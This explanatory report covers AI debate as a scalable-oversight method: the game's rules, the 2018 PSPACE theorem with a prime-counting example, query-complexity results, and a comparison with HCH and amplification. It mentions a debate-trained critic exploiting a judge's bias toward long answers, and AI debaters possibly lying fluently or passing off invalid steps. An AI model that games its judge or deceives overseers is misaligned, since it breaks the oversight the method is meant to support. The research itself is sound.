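# Optimal AI debate as a definition of what an idealized judge would conclude

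## The debate game, its judge and three meanings of its answer

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI debaters argue over a question before a weaker judge, who names a winner. The judge is usually a person but can be a program or a smaller AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Much of the interest in debate comes from the theoretical claim that, if both debaters argue perfectly, a quick and limited judge can settle questions far beyond what that judge could work out alone. Some researchers therefore treat the verdict as representing what the judge would conclude after unlimited reflection. Whether it can represent that depends on what the "answer" of a debate means.

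### The rules, and why they are rules for training

The simplest version of the game runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. Each debater tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

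The judge also needs an instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggest, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Unlike a court or a school debating club, the game doesn't assign sides, so no debater has to defend a falsehood. A debater can win by exposing one flaw in one of the opponent's points, however many other points the opponent made. This keeps debates short because the argument only has to follow the point in dispute. The judge must also be able to check something. If the debaters see a coin land but the judge never does, arguing about heads or tails is useless.

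The proposal starts from a difficulty in teaching AI systems what people want. A person can demonstrate the right behavior for easy tasks and can at least grade the result for harder ones, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Grading fails when the result has flaws too subtle for the grader to notice. A second system could point out those flaws, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the criticism of that criticism. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until the judge can decide.

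During training, the verdict serves as the reward. The two debaters can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do, and developers can save human time by training another model to predict the judge's verdicts. After training, no debate is needed, so the system states its answer and the process stops after step 2. Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments with human players, explained the emphasis on training in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP. She said that one transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the loser played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. A single debate gives little reason to assume this, but long training in which debaters lose games by missing criticisms gives more reason.

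### Optimal play in the vacation debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice goes first and answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) adds an argument about the weather. The tree below combines the two versions and also lets a debater say nothing. A win for Alice counts as +1 and a win for Bob as −1.

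```
Alice: Alaska.  Bob: Bali.  Alice to move:
|
|-- "Your passport won't arrive in time."
|     |-- Bob is silent ................................ +1
|     `-- Bob: "Expedited service takes two weeks." .... -1
|
|-- "Bali is way too hot."
|     |-- Bob is silent ................................ +1
|     `-- Bob: "You prefer too hot to too cold."
|           |-- Alice is silent ........................ -1
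|           `-- Alice: "Alaska is warm in the summer."
|                 |-- Bob is silent .................... +1
|                 `-- Bob: "It's January." ............. -1
|
`-- "Wait, no... Hawaii!" .............................. -1
```

We solve the tree by working back from its ends. On the passport line, Bob chooses between silence, worth +1, and the expedited service, worth −1. Bob wants the lower number, so the line is worth −1. On the weather line, Bob's last choice is again between +1 and −1, so Alice's remark about the summer is worth −1. Silence at that point is also worth −1, so Bob can secure −1 by letting the debate reach it. Switching to Hawaii is worth −1 too, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. Alice wants the highest number, but all three options are worth −1, so Alaska loses to Bali however well Alice argues.

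Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, separate this argument phase from the earlier choice of answers. Once the debaters know how each pair of answers will score, choosing an answer is itself a small game. Suppose that only Alaska and Bali are on offer and that the rules treat both debaters alike. Bali then scores +1 against Alaska, Alaska scores −1 against Bali, and matching answers score 0. Both debaters should open with Bali, so a well-trained system's opening answer is useful even without the debate.

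Optimal play means that each debater uses the strategy that does best against the best possible opponent. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither debater gains by changing its own, as when both answer "Bali" to a question about where to go on vacation and are ready to defend it. A two-player zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but they all give the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. When the rules treat the debaters alike, this value is always zero, so it doesn't identify an answer to the question. The useful form of the game value is the answer that a given judge endorses when both debaters play optimally.

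The judge never sees the whole tree, because a single debate leaves out jet lag, the price of flights and much else in the full reason for choosing Bali. But if Alice is good at predicting which arguments win, and the passport was the best objection Alice could find, the other objections would probably have failed too. Similarly, an amateur can compare two Go professionals by watching one game and counting the score. Barnes distinguishes the game tree, which holds every reply a debater could make, including bluffs that support nothing, from the argument tree, which holds the claims that bear on the answer.

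### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

The solution of the vacation tree depends entirely on the numbers at its ends, which the judge supplies. None of the five rules ensures that those numbers favor honest answers. Irving and colleagues rely instead on a central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it is, they hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth in every equilibrium, that ordinary training methods can come close to an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as ones trained with no safety measures.

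Some early evidence for debate came from an informal game between people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions until one pixel could settle the matter. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is more cautious about this game. A judge can ruin it by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to lie quickly and fluently. An AI debater might not have this difficulty, so the honest players may have won partly because people lie clumsily.

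### The complexity classes

The theoretical case for debate replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm to determine which questions a debate could then settle. "Fast" here means that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*². For an input of length 100, *n*² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

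P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, such as whether a given number is prime. NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, a delivery route shorter than 500 kilometers may be hard to find, but anyone who has the route can add up its length. Most researchers believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). In late November, amid talk of secret breakthroughs, Basu and Sabin (2026) still described a solution as hypothetical in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*.

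MA is like NP, except that the checker may flip coins and has a small chance of error. An example is the question of whether some choice of constants makes two enormous algebraic formulas agree everywhere. The proof lists the constants, and the checker puts random numbers into both formulas and compares the results.

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win at Go on an *n*-by-*n* board within *n*² moves. A program can try every line of play while storing only the current one. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time. An example is whether three colors are enough to color a network of 2ⁿ points, described by a short program, so that no two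 linked points match. The proof is a list of 2ⁿ colors, which is too long for any judge to read.

Each class in the sequence P, NP, MA, PSPACE, NEXP contains the one before it. A fast judge working alone can answer questions in P, and one who checks an adviser's proof can answer questions in NP. The 2018 theorem shows that debate with optimal play lets the judge answer questions in PSPACE. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) cites NEXP for a version with cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent.

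### The true answer, the idealized verdict and the game value

The judge in the 2018 theorem is limited but never wrong, a simplification that Irving and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem lets one treat three meanings of the debate's answer as the same, but with a human judge they can differ.

One meaning is the true answer, which in the vacation example is the trip that would in fact go best. Kovařík and Carey give every answer a number for its distance from the truth. For a choice of restaurant, the number could be how dissatisfied the diner would be. They call the outcome's distance from the truth the debate error, and they call a debate truth-promoting if this error is zero at every equilibrium, whatever the facts of the case.

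Another meaning is the idealized verdict, which is what the judge would conclude after correctly applying their own standards to every part of the argument tree. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a related but more ambitious idea, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. This is the answer a person would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge at hand and unlimited time to think. According to the article, the idea may not be well defined for actual people, because their moral judgments come from a messy mix of processes and reasoning is only part of that mix.

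The game value depends on the actual judge, including the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that expedited passport service no longer exists. The −1 at the end of the passport line becomes +1, Bob has no winning reply there, and Alice can win the whole debate by raising the passport issue. This one mistaken belief changes the game value from Bali to Alaska, while the idealized verdict is still Bali. An optimal Alice will exploit the mistake even though a careless one might miss it, so a judge who is right about nearly everything can still have a bad game value.

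Judge errors of this kind occur in practice. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied a weaker judge supervising a stronger model. In preliminary experiments, the debater acting as critic soon dominated by writing at length, because the judge was biased toward long answers. The researchers regard such judge hacking as the default outcome unless the rules restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words stopped it but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

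The result of a debate can also differ from the idealized verdict because the debaters are weak. The expedited passport service helps the case for Bali only if Bob thinks of it. More computing power does not always help, since some arguments contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. Even a careful judge may then reach the wrong answer when real systems debate as well as they can.

The gap between the idealized verdict and the truth comes instead from errors in the judge's standards. The weather argument depends on the judge's preference for too hot over too cold. If the judge sincerely holds that view, applies it correctly, and then spends two miserable weeks in the heat, Bali was a mistake even though it was both the game value and the idealized verdict. To tell which gap an error belongs to, we need to know what the judge would accept as a correction. If the judge gives weight to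 past trips, a debater can point out that the last tropical holiday went badly, and the false belief about heat is an ordinary error that argument can remove. If the judge dismisses such evidence on principle, argument can't correct the belief, and the error lies in the judge's standards.

Theorems about debate mostly concern the first gap. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer in one step. It proves that its protocol is complete, meaning that the defender of a correct claim can always win, and sound, meaning that an honest opponent defeats an incorrect claim with overwhelming probability. However, a human still decides the last subclaim, so the guarantee is only as good as the human's answers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes a computation too large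 to run, which works through the whole argument and asks people to judge the subclaims where it ends. The theory assumes that this computation would give a safe answer, and debate is a way to skip most of its steps. If people err systematically, the full computation may already be unsafe, and debate would not help even if it reproduced the result perfectly.

Buhl and colleagues therefore keep the two matters separate in their safety argument for a debate-trained research system. They need to show, among other things, that the debaters are honest at equilibrium, and they assume that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. They also exclude questions involving value judgments and keep to areas where they expect people to have less systematic bias. Testing the assumption about human input requires a source of truth other than the debate itself. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*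 recommends starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, but people most want debate for questions whose answers nobody knows in advance.

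## The 2018 theorem that a fast judge of perfect debaters can settle PSPACE

Complexity theory is a convenient setting for asking how much a weak judge can learn from strong debaters, because its questions have definite answers whether or not anybody knows them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, H, which takes in a question q and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice always argues for "yes" and Bob for "no", which is simpler than the full game, where each debater picks an answer.

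### Each statement adds a quantifier

A judge with no debaters outputs H(q) and can settle only the questions in P.

Suppose Alice may make one statement, x. The judge outputs H(q, x), and if Alice plays perfectly, the verdict is "yes" exactly when some x would persuade the judge. Logicians write this as ∃x H(q, x), where ∃ means "there exists". Questions of this form make up NP. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if Alice names the 300 people, the judge only has to check that 44,850 pairs are friends.

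Letting Bob reply allows the judge to settle more questions still. Suppose the question is whether a given circuit, which is a network of simple logic gates, can be replaced by a smaller one that gives the same output on every input. Alice proposes a smaller circuit x. The judge can't confirm that the two always agree, because a circuit with 100 input wires has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. But if they disagree on some input y, Bob can name it, and the judge can run both circuits on y. Alice can beat every reply exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for all".

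These symbols describe the same calculation as working backward from the ends of the vacation tree. At each ∃, Alice picks the branch with the highest value, and at each ∀, Bob picks the branch with the lowest. Each additional statement adds another quantifier.

| Statements in the debate | What optimal play computes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
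| n, a fixed number | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …), with n quantifiers | ΣₙP |
| a number that grows polynomially with the length of q | the same formula, with as many quantifiers as statements | PSPACE |

Irving and colleagues match these levels to ways of training AI. Training a model to copy human answers corresponds to P. Rewarding a model for answers people can check corresponds to NP, and training models to play games against each other corresponds to the levels above NP.

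### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper covers the bottom row of the table. For any problem L in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer to every instance of L.

The published proof takes two sentences because it borrows the textbook result that a formula with polynomially many alternating quantifiers can express any PSPACE problem. Proving that result is most of the work, and the proof is itself a kind of debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches it in a footnote.

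Take a program whose complete state, including its place in its own instructions, fits in s bits. There are 2ˢ possible states. A program that returns to an earlier state will go round in circles forever, so one that finishes must do so in fewer than 2ˢ steps. We can let it sit in its final state after that. Alice claims that 2ˢ steps lead from the starting state to "yes". The debate then goes like this:

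1. Alice writes down the state of the program at the halfway point.
2. Bob picks the half of the run that he disputes.
3. They repeat this on the disputed half until it is one step long.
4. The judge carries out that step and sees whether Alice was right about it.

If Alice's claim is true, she can state the true midpoint every time. Both halves are true, so it doesn't matter which one Bob picks. If the claim is false, no midpoint can make both halves true, since two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob can therefore pick a false half every time, and the last step will fail the judge's check. A program with 100 bits of state may run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps (about 10³⁰), but the debate about it takes only 100 rounds.

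Conversely, every question that such a debate can settle is in PSPACE, however brilliant the debaters are. A debate of 50 one-bit statements, for example, can end in 2⁵⁰ ways, roughly a million billion. As with Go, a program can still find the game value by trying the endings one after another, storing only the current line of play and the best result so far at each turn. This is very slow, but it needs little more than 100 bits of memory beyond what the judge's algorithm uses.

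### Counting the primes up to 32

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. A small case is counting the primes up to 32, of which there are 11: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 and 31. If Alice claims there are 12, she must say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to 12.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
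|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 11 | 6 in 1–16 and 6 in 17–32 | 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 6 | 5 | 3 in 17–24 and 3 in 25–32 | 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 2 | 0 in 25–28 and 3 in 29–32 | 29–32 |
| 29–32 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 29–30 and 2 in 31–32 | 31–32 |
| 31–32 | 2 | 1 | 1 at 31 and 1 at 32 | 32 |

After five halvings, Alice has to claim that 32 is prime. The judge sees that 32 is even, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, for instance by claiming 7 in the lower half and 5 in the upper, but Bob would then have disputed the lower half. If Alice had said 11 and split it truthfully, Bob would have had nothing false to dispute, so the answer under optimal play is 11.

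The judge has done five additions and checked one number. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the judge would need 100 additions and one primality test, which a computer can do in an instant. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite, from 1987, takes about 2⁵⁰ steps to count those primes directly. Alice has to know the counts, and the theorem assumes that she does.

The same halving can settle a dispute about a long physical simulation, but only if the simulation is deterministic. For example, if Alice claims that a fair coin came up heads a thousand times in a row, no single toss is implausible, so Bob can't point to a false step. The theorem applies again if the random numbers are fixed in advance as part of the question, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to predict the outcome.

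### The theorem picks the judge to suit the problem

The order of the quantifiers in Theorem 1 matters a good deal for how one reads it. The theorem starts from a problem and then supplies a judge:

For every problem L in PSPACE, there is a judge H such that, for every question q about L, the value of the debate game under H is the true answer.

It does not start from a particular person and promise that debates before that person come out true.

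A single judge is enough for all of PSPACE if every question comes with a program that defines its answer, because the halving debate only requires the judge to carry out one step of a program, which a patient person could do with pencil and paper. But nobody has a program that defines the best vacation, and without one the judge has no rule to apply when the debate ends.

For a judge chosen in advance, the game value still exists, because the tree is finite and can be solved backward from its ends. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, cite the standard result that, in a game where both players see every move, each has an optimal strategy that involves no chance. This calculation doesn't depend on what is true. Suppose the judge thinks that 1 is prime. The game value is then 12. Alice can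 defend the claim of 12 primes by splitting it into 7 and 5, but if she honestly says 11, she will lose because Bob can steer the debate down to the number 1.

The idealized verdict is still 11, because it doesn't change when the judge has merely misremembered a fact, as with the passport in the vacation debate. This gap between the judge's verdict and the idealized one doesn't arise in the theorem, because we can choose a judge who tests for primes correctly.

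Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit a debate. They leave open whether humans are above that threshold. One worry is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They suggest remedies such as taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and training judges.

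They also describe a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob defends the lemma. The dispute narrows until the debaters agree on three premises: a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique. Alice still denies that the free functor is therefore unique. The judge can see that the conclusion follows without knowing what a functor is, so Bob wins. Alice can't switch to another lemma, because she named this one as the first mistake.

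This is close to what the theorem needs, since the judge checks one small step by its form alone. But Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy. People may not be good at checking inferences whose terms mean nothing to them, and a debater might find an invalid step that looks valid. A mathematical proof also comes already divided into steps. The prime debate works because the counts for two halves add up to the count for the whole. It is much less clear how to add the price of a flight to a dislike of cold weather, and Irving and colleagues say the method may not give the right outcome when considerations combine in more complicated ways.

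### Whether the judge could manage alone

The claim that debate lets a judge settle questions the judge could not settle alone rests on the assumption that PSPACE is larger than P. If the two classes were equal, a polynomial-time algorithm could answer every PSPACE question without debaters. Debaters might still make the judge's job easier in the prime debate, but they would not expand the set of questions a polynomial-time judge can settle.

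Nobody has proved the assumption that P and PSPACE differ. A proof that they are equal would also show that P equals NP, because NP lies between them, and on December 3, 2026, Fortnow described P versus NP on Computational Complexity as still open. A proof that they differ could in principle arrive while P versus NP stayed open, but in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow wrote that researchers still lack a technique for separating the traditional classes. He was writing about Anthropic's proof of a result about formulas built from addition and multiplication, which many had seen as a step toward such a technique. In the same post, he notes that nobody knows whether polynomial-time algorithms can solve all the problems in #P, a class of counting problems where each item is quick to check. Counting primes is in #P, so even in this example nobody has proved that the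 judge needs the debaters.

Fortnow is sure that P and NP differ, but does not expect a proof in this lifetime "by man or machine". After the same week's results, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof is not far off. Such a proof would also show that debate lets a fast judge settle problems it could not settle alone, since any problem in NP but outside P is also in PSPACE.

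Some caution is warranted because respected beliefs about computational hardness can be wrong. Earlier in 2026, an algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic problem about logical formulas needs exponential time. The problem is in NP, but the algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so whether P equals NP remains open. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm will never beat the programs already used for such problems. An algorithm that proved P equal to PSPACE might likewise be too slow to replace a single debate.

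### Competing provers before 2018

Irving and colleagues built on a decades-old theory that had nothing to do with training AI. In that theory, the debaters are usually called "provers" and the judge a "verifier". Drucker traces its history in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*. In 1976 Stockmeyer and Wrathall matched debates of a fixed number of rounds with the levels of the hierarchy in the first table. That same year, Chandra and Stockmeyer let the number of rounds grow polynomially and showed that such debates settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which is the mathematics behind Theorem 1. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer published a further paper on the subject in 1981. The 2018 paper added the proposal to train AI systems on the game.

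In 1992 Shamir proved that Alice and a judge are enough for all of PSPACE if random coin flips replace Bob, which at first looks like an argument against having two debaters. A true claim always passes the judge's test and a false one passes at most half the time, so the judge can repeat the test until the chance of accepting a false claim is negligible.

Coin flips would not work in the prime debate as it stands. Alice's false claim of 12 had one false half at each split, and a coin would have to pick that half five times in a row, which happens once in 32 attempts. With 100 halvings, the judge would almost never catch Alice. Shamir's proof avoids this problem by translating the question into algebra. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a lie about one of them shows up at almost any point the judge checks. We have no such translation for arguments about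 vacations or medical treatments, so there the judge needs an opponent who knows where the flaw is.

Other researchers changed what the debaters can see. In 1997, Feige and Kilian studied games in which the judge exchanges private messages with each debater. One round of private messages lets the judge settle PSPACE. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* recounts that polynomially many rounds let the judge settle EXP, the class of problems an algorithm can solve in exponential time. The PSPACE limit no longer applies because the program that searched the tree relied on both debaters seeing every statement. If Alice doesn't know what Bob has told the judge, she has to make the same move on many branches, so the program can't solve them one at a time. Cross-examination also restricts what a debater knows, and it lets the judge settle NEXP.

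### How little of the debate the judge must read

Even a debate of polynomial length may be far too long for a person to read. Condon and colleagues imagine a voter too busy to catch more than a few moments of a debate between two candidates. They prove that if the candidates use the right format, the voter can read a few randomly chosen bits and work out who won with near certainty. The number of bits stays constant as the question gets longer, and the number of coin flips needed to choose them grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

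The debaters write their statements in an error-correcting code, in which any two different messages differ in many places, and Alice ends with a proof that can be spot-checked. A false claim then leaves errors throughout the transcript, so a random check has a good chance of finding one. Drucker later shortened these debates to a length nearly proportional to the size of the judge's original circuit.

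This result counts only the bits the judge reads from the debate, not those read from the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must read to decide correctly when both debaters play optimally. The judge is deterministic but can choose each bit to read based on the bits already read. The debate can be any length.

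They show that for PSPACE problems this number is O(log n), meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed multiple of log n, where n is the length of the question in bits and the logarithm is to base 2. The method is to hold a second debate about what the judge would have decided in the first one:

1. Alice and Bob hold the ordinary debate from the 2018 theorem. Nobody has read it yet.
2. The judge's algorithm is equivalent to a circuit with some number m of gates. Alice writes down the value that every gate would have if the judge ran this circuit on the whole debate.
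3. Bob either accepts this or gives the number of one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs.
4. The judge reads the number, which takes log m bits, and then reads the value of that gate and its two inputs, which takes 3 more.

If Alice has filled in the circuit correctly, Bob has no wrong gate to name, and the final gate shows who won. If the judge would have ruled for Bob, then either Alice's final gate shows this or Bob can name a wrong gate. The total is log m + 3 bits. Since m grows polynomially with n, log m is at most a fixed multiple of log n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the challenge cross-examination, although it doesn't involve an earlier copy of the opponent.

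A debate could instead walk through the circuit one gate at a time, from the output down to a single input, but the judge would then have to read a bit for every gate on the path. Alice has to write far more when she writes out the gates, but the judge reads far less. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge reads 23 bits instead of 1,001.

There is also a lower bound of log n on the number of bits the judge must read, if the right answer can depend on any of the n bits in the question. A judge who reads ℓ bits one after another could read fewer than 2ˡ different positions, counting every way the reading might go, and each of the n bits must be among them. Letting the judge flip coins and err a third of the time lowers the bound by at most 3 bits. This doesn't conflict with the busy voter example, which didn't count bits read from the question.

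Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, whatever its complexity, but 20 is the lower bound, since log₂ 1,000,000 is about 19.9. The number their method guarantees depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If the circuit has n² gates, which is a trillion here, the judge reads 40 bits to find the gate and 3 to check it. The total of 43 is still very few for a question of a million bits.

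Closing the gap between the two bounds is hard because stronger lower bounds for debate would imply stronger lower bounds for circuits. Suppose somebody proved that an explicit problem requires at least log n + 6 bits. A problem solved by a circuit with m gates never requires more than log m + 3 bits, so every circuit for that problem would need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues could cite for an explicit problem was about 5n, so such a proof would have set a new record in circuit complexity.

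A bound of 8n would no longer be a record, because a different method has since produced a stronger one. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that OpenAI's November proof about matrix multiplication also contained the first circuit lower bound that grows faster than any fixed multiple of n. The bound is for checking whether all the items in a list are different. It doesn't show that debates about lists require more reading, because a problem can need a large circuit and still have a debate that the judge can settle by reading a few bits.

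### Bits read and hours spent

When the judge is a known algorithm, the result on query complexity comes very close to the reading of debate that this report examines. At optimal play, a judge who looks at only 43 bits gives the same verdict as one who studies the whole transcript and applies every rule correctly, so the game value agrees with the idealized verdict.

The 43 bits can't be converted into minutes of a person's time. In step 2 Alice fills in the judge's circuit, so everyone must know the circuit, but no one can write one down for a doctor's judgment about a patient. Even if the debaters could agree on the steps of the doctor's reasoning, Bob might dispute the step about whether this patient could tolerate a certain drug. The answer is one bit, but the doctor may need all afternoon to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges whose workings are hidden, and questions that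 only human values can settle, among their open problems. They also ask whether debates between real language models show the same logarithmic growth.

A judge who reads so little also depends on Bob to find Alice's mistakes. Someone who read the whole transcript might notice a mistake that Bob overlooked, but the judge who reads 43 bits looks only where Bob points. If Bob doesn't point to anything, none of Alice's trillion gate values are checked. The theorem rules out such oversights by assuming that Bob has unlimited computing power, which no real debater has.

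Irving and colleagues raised a milder version of the problem in 2018. They imagined a debate of 100 statements before a judge who can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory this judge is as good as any other, but they suspected people would find it unnatural to judge arguments this way and might make more mistakes.

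## Debate compared with a tree of consulted humans

A definition of what a person would conclude under ideal conditions doesn't have to involve debate. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano called it the best way he then knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he admitted that it had plenty of problems.

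Barnes gave Filan the example of Hugh deciding where to go on vacation. Hugh asks one copy of himself which climates he likes, another what the flights cost, and a third whether his passport is ready. Each copy can pass parts of its task to further copies. The answers come back up the tree, and the Hugh at the top picks a destination. The hope is that we can trust the whole tree because it consists entirely of people trying to give good answers.

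The definition doesn't always pick out one answer. Suppose Hugh passes the vacation question on unchanged and repeats whatever comes back. "Bali" is then consistent with the definition, but so is any other answer. A limit on the depth of the tree solves this, because the copies at the bottom have to answer unaided.

### Training a model to imitate the tree

Nobody can assemble the tree, but a model might learn to give roughly the same answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a method for training such a model, called iterated amplification.

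1. A person receives a question and writes a subquestion.
2. The current model answers it. The person may ask more subquestions, each depending on the answers so far.
3. The person combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that final answer directly.
5. The process repeats with the improved model.

At first the model's answers are useless, so it can learn only what the person can answer alone. The person can then use the model's answers to simple questions to handle slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. If the person asks four subquestions each time and every round adds one level, after ten rounds the model imitates a tree with over a million people at the bottom. The finished model answers immediately and may reach its answer in a completely different way from the tree.

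Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers. However, a hand-written program took the person's place, so the experiments didn't test whether people can split up real questions.

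### One path through the tree

Debate grew out of this work and, Irving told Quanta Magazine, "became a variant of that scheme". Irving and colleagues explain the connection through two definitions of PSPACE. One uses games of polynomial length, as in the 2018 theorem. The other uses recursion of polynomial depth, where a procedure calls itself on parts of a problem and combines the results.

To count the primes up to 32 in HCH, Hugh asks one copy of himself to count those from 1 to 16 and another to count those from 17 to 32, then adds the results. The copies do the same with their own halves. The tree has five levels below Hugh and 63 people in all, who check 32 numbers and do 31 additions. A debate about the same count follows one branch of this tree, so its judge needs only five additions and one check. Barnes pictures one debater holding the tree in mind while the other searches it for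 a faulty leaf. If a strong opponent can't find one, the judge has evidence about all the leaves.

Christiano argued in a comment on Abram Demski's *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020) that the equivalence holds in both directions. Suppose each person, judge or copy, has X minutes.

- HCH can work out who wins a debate. Each copy receives a position in the debate, asks other copies how the possible next statements would turn out, and reports the best result for the debater whose turn it is. The copies at the ends act as judges.
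- A judge can settle a debate about HCH. Alice states HCH's answer and the subanswers behind it. Bob disputes one of them, and they continue down the tree until the judge only has to repeat a single consultation.

This equivalence also preserves Hugh's mistakes. If he thinks 1 is prime, his copies will arrive at the game value of 12 instead of the idealized verdict of 11. HCH is therefore closer to the game value than to the idealized verdict, unless Hugh thinks to ask a copy to look up the definition of a prime.

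### Who thinks of the subquestions

In amplification, a person or a model imitating that person chooses the subquestions. Debaters choose what to raise, and they may be much better at choosing than the person is.

Rohin Shah, commenting on Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, argued that HCH and amplification need a person who can find a good way to split any question they can't answer directly into small tasks. Debate needs only that a good split exists and that a person can check each piece of it. Debate therefore assumes more about the AI systems, which have to find the split themselves.

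This difference can change the answer. Suppose Bali is closed to visitors in January and none of Hugh's copies thinks to ask about closures. HCH will still recommend Bali. In a debate, Alice can mention the closure and show the judge the notice. The idealized verdict accounts for everything relevant to the question, so debate comes closer to it than HCH does here.

Debate also needs less depth than the tree when there are many options. Suppose there are 1,024 possible destinations and Hugh can compare only two at a time. In a debate, Alice names the best destination, Bob names a rival, and the judge compares the two. The debate has depth two however many destinations there are. In the tree, Hugh splits the list in half, asks one copy of himself for the best destination in each half, and compares their answers. Each copy does the same with its half. This takes ten levels, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.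 The tree's depth grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations.

According to Irving and colleagues, this advantage disappears if amplification trains its subquestion-writing model to expose flaws in the answers, because that model then does Bob's job. Training the debaters on statements written by people can also bring debate closer to amplification.

Some questions need logarithmic depth even in debate. If the debaters disagree about the average of a million temperature readings, they have to halve the set 20 times to reach a single reading. They also have to describe each subset in a way the judge can understand.

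Debate relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Ordinary amplification relies on a similar assumption, that lying is harder than questioning a lie, with a person asking the questions. Both assumptions fail for an argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

### Hubinger's complexity results

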